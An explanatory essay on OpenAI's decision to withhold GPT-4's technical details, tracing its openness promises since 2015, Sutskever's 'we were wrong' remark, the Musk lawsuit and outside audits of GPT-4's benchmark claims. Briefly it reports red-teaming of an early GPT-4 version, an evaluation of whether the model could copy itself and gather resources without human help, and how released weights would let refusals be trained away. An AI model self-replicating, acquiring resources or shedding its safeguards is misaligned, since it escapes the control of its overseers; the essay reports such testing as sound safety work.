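# OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's technical details, and Ilya Sutskever's "we were wrong" about openness

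## What OpenAI meant by "open" before GPT-4, 2015 to 2022

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. On March 14, 2023, it released GPT-4, a language model, with a technical report that left out the model's architecture, size, training data, training method, hardware and compute. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The next day Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then its chief scientist, told the news site The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. Many researchers thought OpenAI had broken a promise. Whether it had depends on what its founders promised, and they used the word "open" loosely.

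A developer can make its work on AI available in several ways. It can publish research papers, which explain ideas and report results so that others can build on them. It can disclose a particular model's technical details, meaning the architecture, size, data, training method, hardware and compute that another team would need to rebuild it. A paper may include all, some or none of these. The developer can also release code to train or run a model, though training code isn't enough to produce a working model without data and computing power. It can release the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer, who cannot take them back. Or the developer can sell access through an interface, where customers send text to its computers and get an answer. The developer then keeps the weights, can watch how people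 use the model and can cut them off. "Open-sourcing", a term borrowed from software, has been used for the release of code, weights and research, so two people can agree that OpenAI should be open and mean different things.

### The founding promises

In its founding announcement on December 11, OpenAI (2015) said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also said it would share any patents with the world and "freely collaborate" with other institutions. It did not list weights or training data, and it encouraged researchers to publish without requiring them to.

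The founders went further in interviews. Sam Altman, who co-chaired the new laboratory with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told the journalist Steven Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AI systems held by many people would contain the occasional bad actor better than a single, far more powerful system could.

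The legal wording was more careful. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and included a copy with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), submitted to California's attorney general. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" and "when applicable" leave the directors wide discretion, and the certificate defines neither. Still, the clause is an undertaking about open source in a charity's founding legal document.

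OpenAI later removed the open-source clause. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing from its litigation with Musk, set the old text beside an amended certificate of April 2020, under which the corporation will "seek to distribute" its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". A company can distribute technology by selling access through an interface, without open-sourcing it. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025), in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure, date the amendment to April 23, 2020. (The Verge's list of trial exhibits prints the 2020 wording under the 2015 date, so the original clause is easy to miss.) Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the laboratory's yearly tax filings and found a smaller, earlier deletion: the 2018 filing dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and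 capabilities along the way".

In private, the founders had never planned to release everything. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages that the litigation and OpenAI made public, include a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". That November, Altman suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI also said publicly that it expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns. It wrote this on an early, undated version of its About page, from when it had 60 full-time staff, and promised on the same page, "We will not keep information private for private benefit".

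### The early case against openness

Six days after the announcement, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the best-known early objection, *Should AI Be Open?*, on his widely read blog Slate Star Codex. He thought Altman and Musk were worrying about the wrong villain, because a Dr. Evil who could control a superhuman AI would be a better outcome than the one he expected. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests a system until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and give him an advantage. But Alexander wrote that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, because if Dr. Good publishes his findings before he has made them safe, Dr. Amoral can download them and run them on his own supercomputer.

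The argument rests on two assumptions, which Alexander stated explicitly. The first is a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in capability from well below human level to far above it, perhaps within weeks. He offered evolution as a precedent. It took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to apes with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons. In a jump like that, Altman's many AIs would not have time to emerge and balance one another. The second assumption is that advanced AI is hard to control, so that tests on a weak system reveal little about its stronger successor. Alexander conceded that openness has a real benefit if progress is slow and control is easy, because nobody can then use sole possession of the technology to seize power. But he did not rate that danger very highly, because governments break up monopolies and he thought the rich having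 better software than everyone else mattered little compared with human extinction.

The danger Alexander describes in the essay comes from publishing the design of a system close to superhuman ability, and nothing OpenAI could have released in 2015 was near that. Someone could accept his whole argument and still publish freely for years, as long as they stopped before their systems got close to that level.

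OpenAI's founders reached more or less that position two weeks later. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk about his recent interviews "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". Hassabis wrote that openness was no panacea for safety and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for counter-arguments. OpenAI hid his name when it published the exchange in 2024, but *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints a copy from the court record that names him in full. OpenAI's founders had set out to rival DeepMind, so Hassabis had an interest of his own in the answer.

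Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied the same day. He fairly summarized Alexander's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has overwhelming amounts of hardware. He concluded that once OpenAI neared its goal, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

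The email is good evidence that the safety argument for secrecy predates OpenAI's commercial products by years. It also puts the early openness in an unflattering light. Three weeks after the laboratory had presented publication to the world as part of its public mission, its research director was describing it to colleagues as a way to hire people. The hiring motive was no pretext, since the other emails of those months are full of anxiety about offers from DeepMind and Google, but applicants and donors could not have learned of it from the announcement. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a blog post of March 5, as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", the quotation in the body of the post broke off just before the words about recruitment. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that outperform people at most economically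 valuable work.)

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, gave outsiders a milder version. In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a draft answer that Musk approved, Brockman wrote that this seemed the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would in all cases give away "all the benefits".

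Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) lay behind much of Alexander's essay, then took up the question in a paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). It treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions. Bostrom expected more openness to do mostly good in the short and medium term, since it spreads useful technology and speeds up research. He saw a danger near the end of a close race, because sharing science and code shortens the leading developer's lead and leaves it less time to pause for safety work. He weighed this danger against the chance that openness would keep a single company or state from monopolizing advanced AI, and against the help outsiders could give with safety if they could see the work. He judged openness about safety techniques and about a developer's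 goals likely to be good on any time scale. His argument is harder to dismiss than Alexander's because it depends only on a close race, not on an overnight jump in capability.

### From the Charter to GPT-3

Competition was another reason for secrecy, besides the fear of careless developers. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to work for Musk at Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. He argued that doing research in the open might therefore make things worse by helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes the email.

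In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles it said it had refined over two years. OpenAI promised to keep publishing most of its research for the time being, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. It did not cite commercial rivalry as a reason to publish less. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, summarizes the Charter more softly, describing such constraints as only "potential". The Charter also briefly restates Bostrom's worry. OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

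The first major test of OpenAI's openness came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued text one word at a time, more fluently than its predecessors. OpenAI published a paper describing the model and released the weights of the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training code and the data. OpenAI explained that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It then released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages it watched for misuse and gave outside research groups early access.

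OpenAI's findings were fairly undramatic. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so the last stage added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but the reason is unclear. The model may never have been dangerous, the delay may have helped, or people may have been unable to spot any machine-written spam.

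In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent computer science graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size. They had built it from OpenAI's paper with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding a model's weights delays others only briefly when the technical details are public and the computing is cheap. A developer who takes the danger seriously has to consider withholding the details too, or accept that others will reproduce the model within a few months.

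OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It published a long paper on the model, but the access it opened in June, seven weeks after the amendment that removed "open source" from the certificate, was only through an interface and at first only for selected users. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for research, that the model was too large for most organizations to run themselves, and that an interface allowed it to respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a model that people had already downloaded. The last of these is a serious safety argument. The first is a commercial one, and in September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary the year before, obtained an exclusive license to the underlying model. That license is hard to reconcile with the old promise to keep nothing private for private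 benefit. OpenAI still released the code and weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022, but by then its most capable language models were available only as a service.

### The promise in court

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024. He alleged, in part, that OpenAI had taken his money on terms it did not keep. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he claimed to have set two conditions for his contributions: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear in January 2026 but let the claim go to trial.

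When the trial opened in April, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of any promise to Musk to "open-source everything", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His claim depends heavily on the word "everything". The 2015 certificate contains a hedged promise about open source, and Altman's remark to Levy came close to an unhedged one, although he made it to a journalist, not a donor. Savitt also confronted Musk with the "Yup" email. When he asked whether xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its own model, Grok, Musk said, "No, but it will", according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

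In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Elon Musk had started xAI as a for-profit if he believed AGI belonged in a nonprofit, open-source company. KTVU's *Live updates* also report that OpenAI said it dropped "open source" from its certificate of incorporation to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. KTVU dates the change to 2022, but the court filing dates it to April 2020. OpenAI's explanation could reflect either Bostrom's fear of a tighter race or Karpathy's fear of helping Google for free.

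On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. OpenAI had argued that the law allows three years for a fraud claim, and that Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, more than five years before the federal suit. The verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it. Because the verdict rested on the deadline, neither the jury nor the judge decided what the founders had promised about openness.

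## What the GPT-4 report withheld and how Sutskever explained it, March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) runs to 98 pages, including a system card, which describes the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards. One paragraph covers how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all modern language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in publicly available and licensed text. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer. OpenAI gave no further details, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to show more to some outside parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness, but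 it did not name the parties or set a date.

Three years earlier, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, had published most of the same facts about GPT-3.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
| Training data | 300 billion tokens: 60% filtered Common Crawl (a scrape of the web), 22% WebText2 (pages gathered by following links), 8% Books1, 8% Books2, 3% Wikipedia (rounded) | "Publicly available" and licensed data; no names or amounts |
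| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Withheld |
| Training method | Next-token prediction; batch size, learning rate and other settings published | Next-token prediction, then human feedback; main training settings withheld |
| Hardware | V100 processors in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |

A reader can check GPT-3's compute figure from its parameter and token counts. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens comes to 3.14 × 10^23 operations. For a model of GPT-3's type, anyone who knows two of the parameter count, token count and training compute can work out the third, so a developer that wants to hide its training compute can't publish both the size of the model and the amount of text.

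The GPT-3 paper also had gaps. Brown and colleagues described Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", without saying where the books came from.

### What OpenAI published instead

Most of the report is about what GPT-4 could do. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it got 86.4 percent right, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported poor results, including a ranking below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests and a 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature.

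Scores like these mean less if a model has seen the questions before, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each exam question, then rescored the exam without the questions that matched. On the LSAT, the law school entrance test, 39 percent of the questions matched, but GPT-4 did better on the rest (169, against 163 overall). On the multiple-choice part of the literature exam, its score fell from 73 to 60 percent, though only ten questions without a match were left. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall. The method misses reworded questions, and OpenAI did not run it on the data from the human-feedback stage. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of tests, had accidentally been included in the training data, and left those results out.

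OpenAI was most forthcoming in the system card. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful behavior out of the model, and OpenAI printed examples of an early version's responses beside the launch version's refusals. OpenAI also described in some detail how it trained those refusals, including how it used GPT-4 itself to grade answers against a written rubric. It released the code of Evals, its software for building and running tests of language models. In *GPT4*, a review published on Interconnects, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert rated the system card among the best things OpenAI had released, but called the report "a dud from a scientific perspective". He was also unenthusiastic about Evals, which he saw as a way to get free work from outsiders in return for access to the model.

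### A forecast without a scale

The report does contain one substantial technical result. Training a model of this size is too expensive to repeat, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how well it would turn out. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and C is its training compute. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the three constants to their results. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it extended the curve to predict the final loss, measured on OpenAI's own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was very close.

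OpenAI published a graph of this, but set the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-4 took 10^25 FLOP. A small model plotted at 0.0001 then took 10^21. If GPT-4 took only 10^24, the small model took 10^20, and its dot is in exactly the same place. The curve does not move either. Write G for GPT-4's total and x for a model's position on the axis, so that C = Gx. The formula becomes

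L = (aG^b)x^b + c

A reader could estimate b, c and the product aG^b from the graph, but could not separate a from G. If b were −0.1 and the product 0.5, a would be about 158 for the larger total and about 126 for the smaller, and the two graphs would be identical. OpenAI could therefore show that its forecast was accurate without disclosing how much computing it had used.

OpenAI made a similar forecast of GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The forecast was also good for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI argued that predicting abilities before training is important for safety and hoped other developers would do the same. They could copy the approach, but they could not learn from the report how large a training run it had worked on.

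### The interview

OpenAI had listed competition and safety together without ranking them, but Sutskever did rank them. An hour after the announcement, reporters asked him how big the model was. He declined to comment, adding, "It's pretty competitive out there", according to *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why* (2023), an MIT Technology Review article. He explained more fully the next day to James Vincent, a reporter at The Verge.

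Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, reports that Sutskever called both reasons, competition and safety, "self evident". Sutskever said GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to make, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models grew more powerful.

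Vincent asked whether legal liability was one reason for keeping the training data secret. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Vincent then asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material, but Sutskever did not reply.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that anyone who believed AI would one day be immensely powerful should see that open-sourcing it was a bad idea. He expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

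Sutskever seems to have used "open-sourcing" to mean both releasing a model and publishing how it was made, though his meaning isn't entirely clear. Someone could agree with him about withholding weights and still want to see a parameter count. The word more naturally suggests releasing a model, but Vincent had asked about research, and the complaint that week was about missing technical details. Fortune (2023) also reported on the same day that Sutskever thought safety would require limiting information about how models were made, once their abilities "could be easily very harmful".

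### The copyright explanation

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, suspected another motive. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* quotes him as finding it "hard to believe" that competition and safety were the only reasons. Artists were then suing Stability AI, which had trained its image generator on LAION-5B. Because that dataset was public, people could check whether their pictures were in it, which possible plaintiffs can't do when a developer keeps its data secret.

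Authors later sued OpenAI anyway, and some of what they found supports Schmidt's suspicion. Hershberger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets*, reports that Books1 and Books2, both listed in the GPT-3 table, came from LibGen, a pirate library. According to a newspaper story carried by ArcaMax, the authors allege that an employee downloaded the books in 2018. OpenAI deleted both collections in 2022, a year before any litigation began, and has said it never deleted any other training dataset. It first said it deleted the two collections because it had stopped using them, then claimed that its reasons were protected by attorney-client privilege.

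In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about deleting pirated books. She thought the messages would probably help show whether OpenAI had infringed copyright willfully, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit (2)* (2025) reported. At a hearing in January, District Judge Sidney Stein told OpenAI that changing its position was "not a good look", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge (1)* (2026) put the possible damages in the billions. But in February Stein reversed the order and held that OpenAI had not waived its privilege, according to MLex's *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books deemed privileged by US judge* (2026).

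OpenAI's reasons for deleting the books remain private, and these reports don't establish that GPT-4 was trained on them. Still, by March 2023 OpenAI knew that the last training data it had listed in detail included pirated books, which it had deleted only the year before. Someone there probably considered lawsuits when deciding what to publish about GPT-4's data. But copyright can't explain why OpenAI also withheld details such as the number of layers and the type of processor, because authors couldn't sue over those.

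### Does the safety argument justify the omissions?

Sutskever gave Vincent only an outline of the safety argument. He said that models are becoming more powerful, and that at some point it will be easy for someone to use one to do great harm, if they want to. This supports secrecy only if disclosure would give malicious or careless people dangerous abilities sooner than they would otherwise get them, and if that harm outweighs the benefit of letting more people study the models, a benefit he acknowledged. Even then, the argument justifies secrecy in March 2023 only if GPT-4 was already dangerous enough, or if knowing how OpenAI made it would help others build something that was.

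OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-4 was not yet very dangerous. Testers found that it could save someone trying to make a weapon several hours of research, but OpenAI judged that access to the model was not enough to succeed. GPT-4 was also poor at writing code to exploit security flaws. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help and found it ineffective, although the center had no access to the final version. The safety argument for withholding GPT-4's details therefore depends mostly on later models.

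If a model is dangerous, the risk of direct misuse is a good reason to keep its weights private, but hardly any reason to hide its number of parameters. With GPT-4's weights, a stranger could have run the model beyond OpenAI's monitoring and trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI warned in the system card that the original model's abilities "remain latent" beneath its safety training, and the early version had answered questions about money laundering and buying unlicensed guns. Knowing the number of parameters would not help a criminal write phishing emails. Turning technical details into a working model takes data, expert staff and a great many processors, and those who have them are mostly rival developers.

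Any safety case for hiding the details must therefore be about rivals. OpenAI feared that a release could set off a race that lowered safety standards, spread bad norms and brought powerful AI sooner, a danger it called "acceleration risk". This is close to Bostrom's worry that a leader could lose the time to be careful. The technical details would help a rival avoid failed experiments. A full account of the data and training method would help it avoid many more than a parameter count alone, though even the count would give it some idea of how much to spend.

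Rivals had also learned a good deal from the launch itself. Lambert thought GPT-4 would be far easier to reproduce now that everyone knew it existed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was doing nothing that others with the resources could not do and was just protecting its market position, Vice reported. If they were right, withholding the details delayed rivals, but probably not by much.

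OpenAI's motives are hard to judge from its secrecy, because a company worried about a race and a company worried about its market share would both hide these details. They would differ over when to launch and how much publicity to seek. Before the release, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong records in prediction contests how changes to its plans would affect acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3's. OpenAI reported this in the system card, and added that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet when a new ability is easy for people to use. It launched in March without the further wait, and reported no forecast of how withholding the technical details would affect acceleration.

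OpenAI spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 and gave concern about acceleration as one reason, which is some evidence that the concern was sincere. But Vice reported that Microsoft's search engine Bing had been using GPT-4 since November 2022, so OpenAI's partner did not have to wait as long as everyone else. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. Hiding the number of parameters does nothing to prevent that, since the demand comes from people seeing what the product can do.

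Acceleration risk gives OpenAI a coherent reason to keep its training method secret, and a weaker one to hide the model's size. But OpenAI did not take measures that its own forecasters expected to work and that would have reduced its sales. It chose secrecy, which also protected its business. That fits what Sutskever told Vincent, that competition was a bigger reason for the secrecy than safety.

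### A change of mind, or a plan carried out?

OpenAI's early record makes it hard to fully accept Sutskever's "we were wrong" as a change of mind. His email of January 2016 had already planned for less openness, and so had the Charter. The reason he gave Vincent, that AGI would be enormously powerful, was also the belief on which he and the others had founded the laboratory, so if it made open-sourcing a bad idea in 2023, it had already done so in 2015.

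Sutskever may have changed his mind on one point, whether OpenAI was right to be open in its early years. In 2016 he thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, but he did not make that exception when he spoke to Vincent. Perhaps he had come to think that even the early openness was a mistake, for instance because it had taught OpenAI's future competitors how to build large models. He did not say so, and he mentioned no event or discovery that had persuaded him.

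OpenAI was probably carrying out an old plan, and Sutskever was probably taking back the broader public promise of 2015. But the plan does not explain why he put competition first in 2023, when in 2016 he had justified future secrecy on grounds of safety.

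## What outsiders could check, and how disclosure has changed since

Researchers outside OpenAI had to work with what the company published. Ben Schmidt, who suspected that copyright was one motive for the secrecy, told Vincent that people could not make informed decisions about where GPT-4 would fail without a better sense of what had gone into it. He compared it to a self-driving car trained without any experience of snow, which he wouldn't trust. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, granted that OpenAI had "every right" as a business to keep its methods secret, but he thought it had set a "bad precedent". He asked how researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong.

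Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons for secrecy were good. She also worried about the centralization of power, and said individual companies shouldn't make these decisions. She wanted agreed rules, with independent third parties helping to judge a model's risks and whether to release it.

Sutskever saw "merit" in the argument that open-sourcing models helps people develop safeguards, because more people would study the models. OpenAI responded by giving certain academic and research institutions access to its systems. This partly addresses Falcon's objection, because researchers who can use a model can find its failures and test some remedies. It does less to address the objection from Schmidt, who wanted to know about the training data, and it doesn't address Whittlestone's, because OpenAI chose who got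 access.

### Checking the bar exam result

OpenAI's best-known claim about GPT-4 was that its score of 298 on a simulated bar exam put it around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where that percentile came from. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The researchers who ran the simulation had said in a draft paper that they used a chart from a recent sitting. On the chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is around the 68th percentile.

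Martínez also compared GPT-4 with first-time candidates only. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, which is twice their official mean on the multiple-choice half. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's passing score and pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the passing score, μ is the mean, and z is the point on a standard normal curve below which the failing share of candidates lies. This put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Among people who passed, it was at about the 45th percentile (the abstract gives 48th) and only the 15th on the essays. These estimates depend on his assumptions, but the July chart doesn't, and it lowers OpenAI's figure by more than 20 points. The researchers who ran the simulation rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

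Martínez could reproduce only part of GPT-4's bar exam score. He gave it the multiple-choice questions in 50 trials, and it got 75.6 percent right on average, close to the original 75.7 percent. The score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5 percent with worked examples. He could not confirm the essay score. The original graders were lawyers without reported training in bar exam grading, and instead of using the official grading guidelines, they compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown.

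He needed access to the model, the chart behind the percentile and a full account of the grading for this, but not GPT-4's architecture, size or training data. OpenAI could have cited the chart in its report without helping a competitor.

### Test questions in the training data

Schmidt's objection is stronger when the question is whether GPT-4 had seen a test before. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, looked at Codeforces, a programming contest site that dates every problem. Horace He, a programmer, had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. OpenAI had said that most of the training data ended in September 2021, so Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from that year. GPT-4 regularly solved those published before September 5 and none of those published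 after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

This doesn't undermine OpenAI's own poor Codeforces result, which came from recent problems.

Ten problems are a small sample, and recent problems might simply be harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4, dated March 14, 2023, Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and mathematical puzzles from the site Project Euler. For each problem they recorded its difficulty, how often it appeared in public code on GitHub, and whether it was published before or after the training cutoff. GPT-4 did better on widely copied problems only if they were published before the cutoff, as one would expect if it had memorized some of the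 solutions. If those problems were just easier, it should have done better on them in both periods.

They could run this test because OpenAI had disclosed the cutoff date and kept one version of the model available. That was enough for dated problems, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions in OpenAI's other exams by date, and OpenAI's own check could miss reworded ones. To settle the matter for those exams, someone has to search the training data. OpenAI could have allowed this without publishing the data, by letting an outside researcher run a better search on OpenAI's computers and report the results.

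### A model that changed

Customers were also unsure whether they were still using the model that OpenAI had tested. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a July 2023 paper by the Stanford and Berkeley computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared GPT-4's March and June versions. The researchers asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, and the share of correct answers fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. When they asked for short computer programs, the share that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent.

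Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. The two Princeton researchers objected in another essay that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", so a change in the model's usual answer had looked like a large loss of ability. The scoring of the programs had a similar problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and his colleagues had counted this as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct. Chen and his colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84 to 51 percent. Either way, GPT-4's behavior had changed a great deal in three months, which is a serious problem for anyone who has built software on it.

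Chen and his colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI offered programmers dated versions of GPT-4, but they had no record of what OpenAI had changed between versions. Knowing the number of parameters would not have helped them. Dated versions are only a temporary solution, because nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on a model once OpenAI has switched it off.

### Outside estimates of size and compute

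Outsiders also tried to work out the technical details. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published what it presented as GPT-4's specifications. It put the model at about 1.8 trillion parameters, with about 280 billion active for each token, and the training data at about 13 trillion tokens. It also reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their top speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be about 67 times GPT-3's.

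A reader can get close to that figure in two ways. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds, so the hardware gives

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × (8.2 × 10^6) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both calculations use numbers from the same leak. It shows that those numbers are consistent with each other, but someone could have carefully invented them to be consistent. OpenAI has never confirmed the parameter count, the token count or the compute. The estimates also don't show what text GPT-4 was trained on, which was the detail Schmidt wanted.

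### What OpenAI has disclosed since

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, including Kapoor, have scored the large developers' disclosures using 100 yes-or-no questions. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), GPT-4 scored 100 percent on the questions about capabilities, 57 percent on risks, 20 percent on data and 14 percent on compute.

Seven months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, asked the same questions but invited developers to submit unpublished information. The average score rose from 37 to 58. OpenAI, again assessed on GPT-4, gained one point. The detailed scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), quotes the GPT-4 report's sentence about competition and safety to explain at least ten of the zeros. OpenAI did get credit for disclosing how it had filtered out erotic text, its protections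 for the workers who labeled data, and Microsoft's ownership of the hardware.

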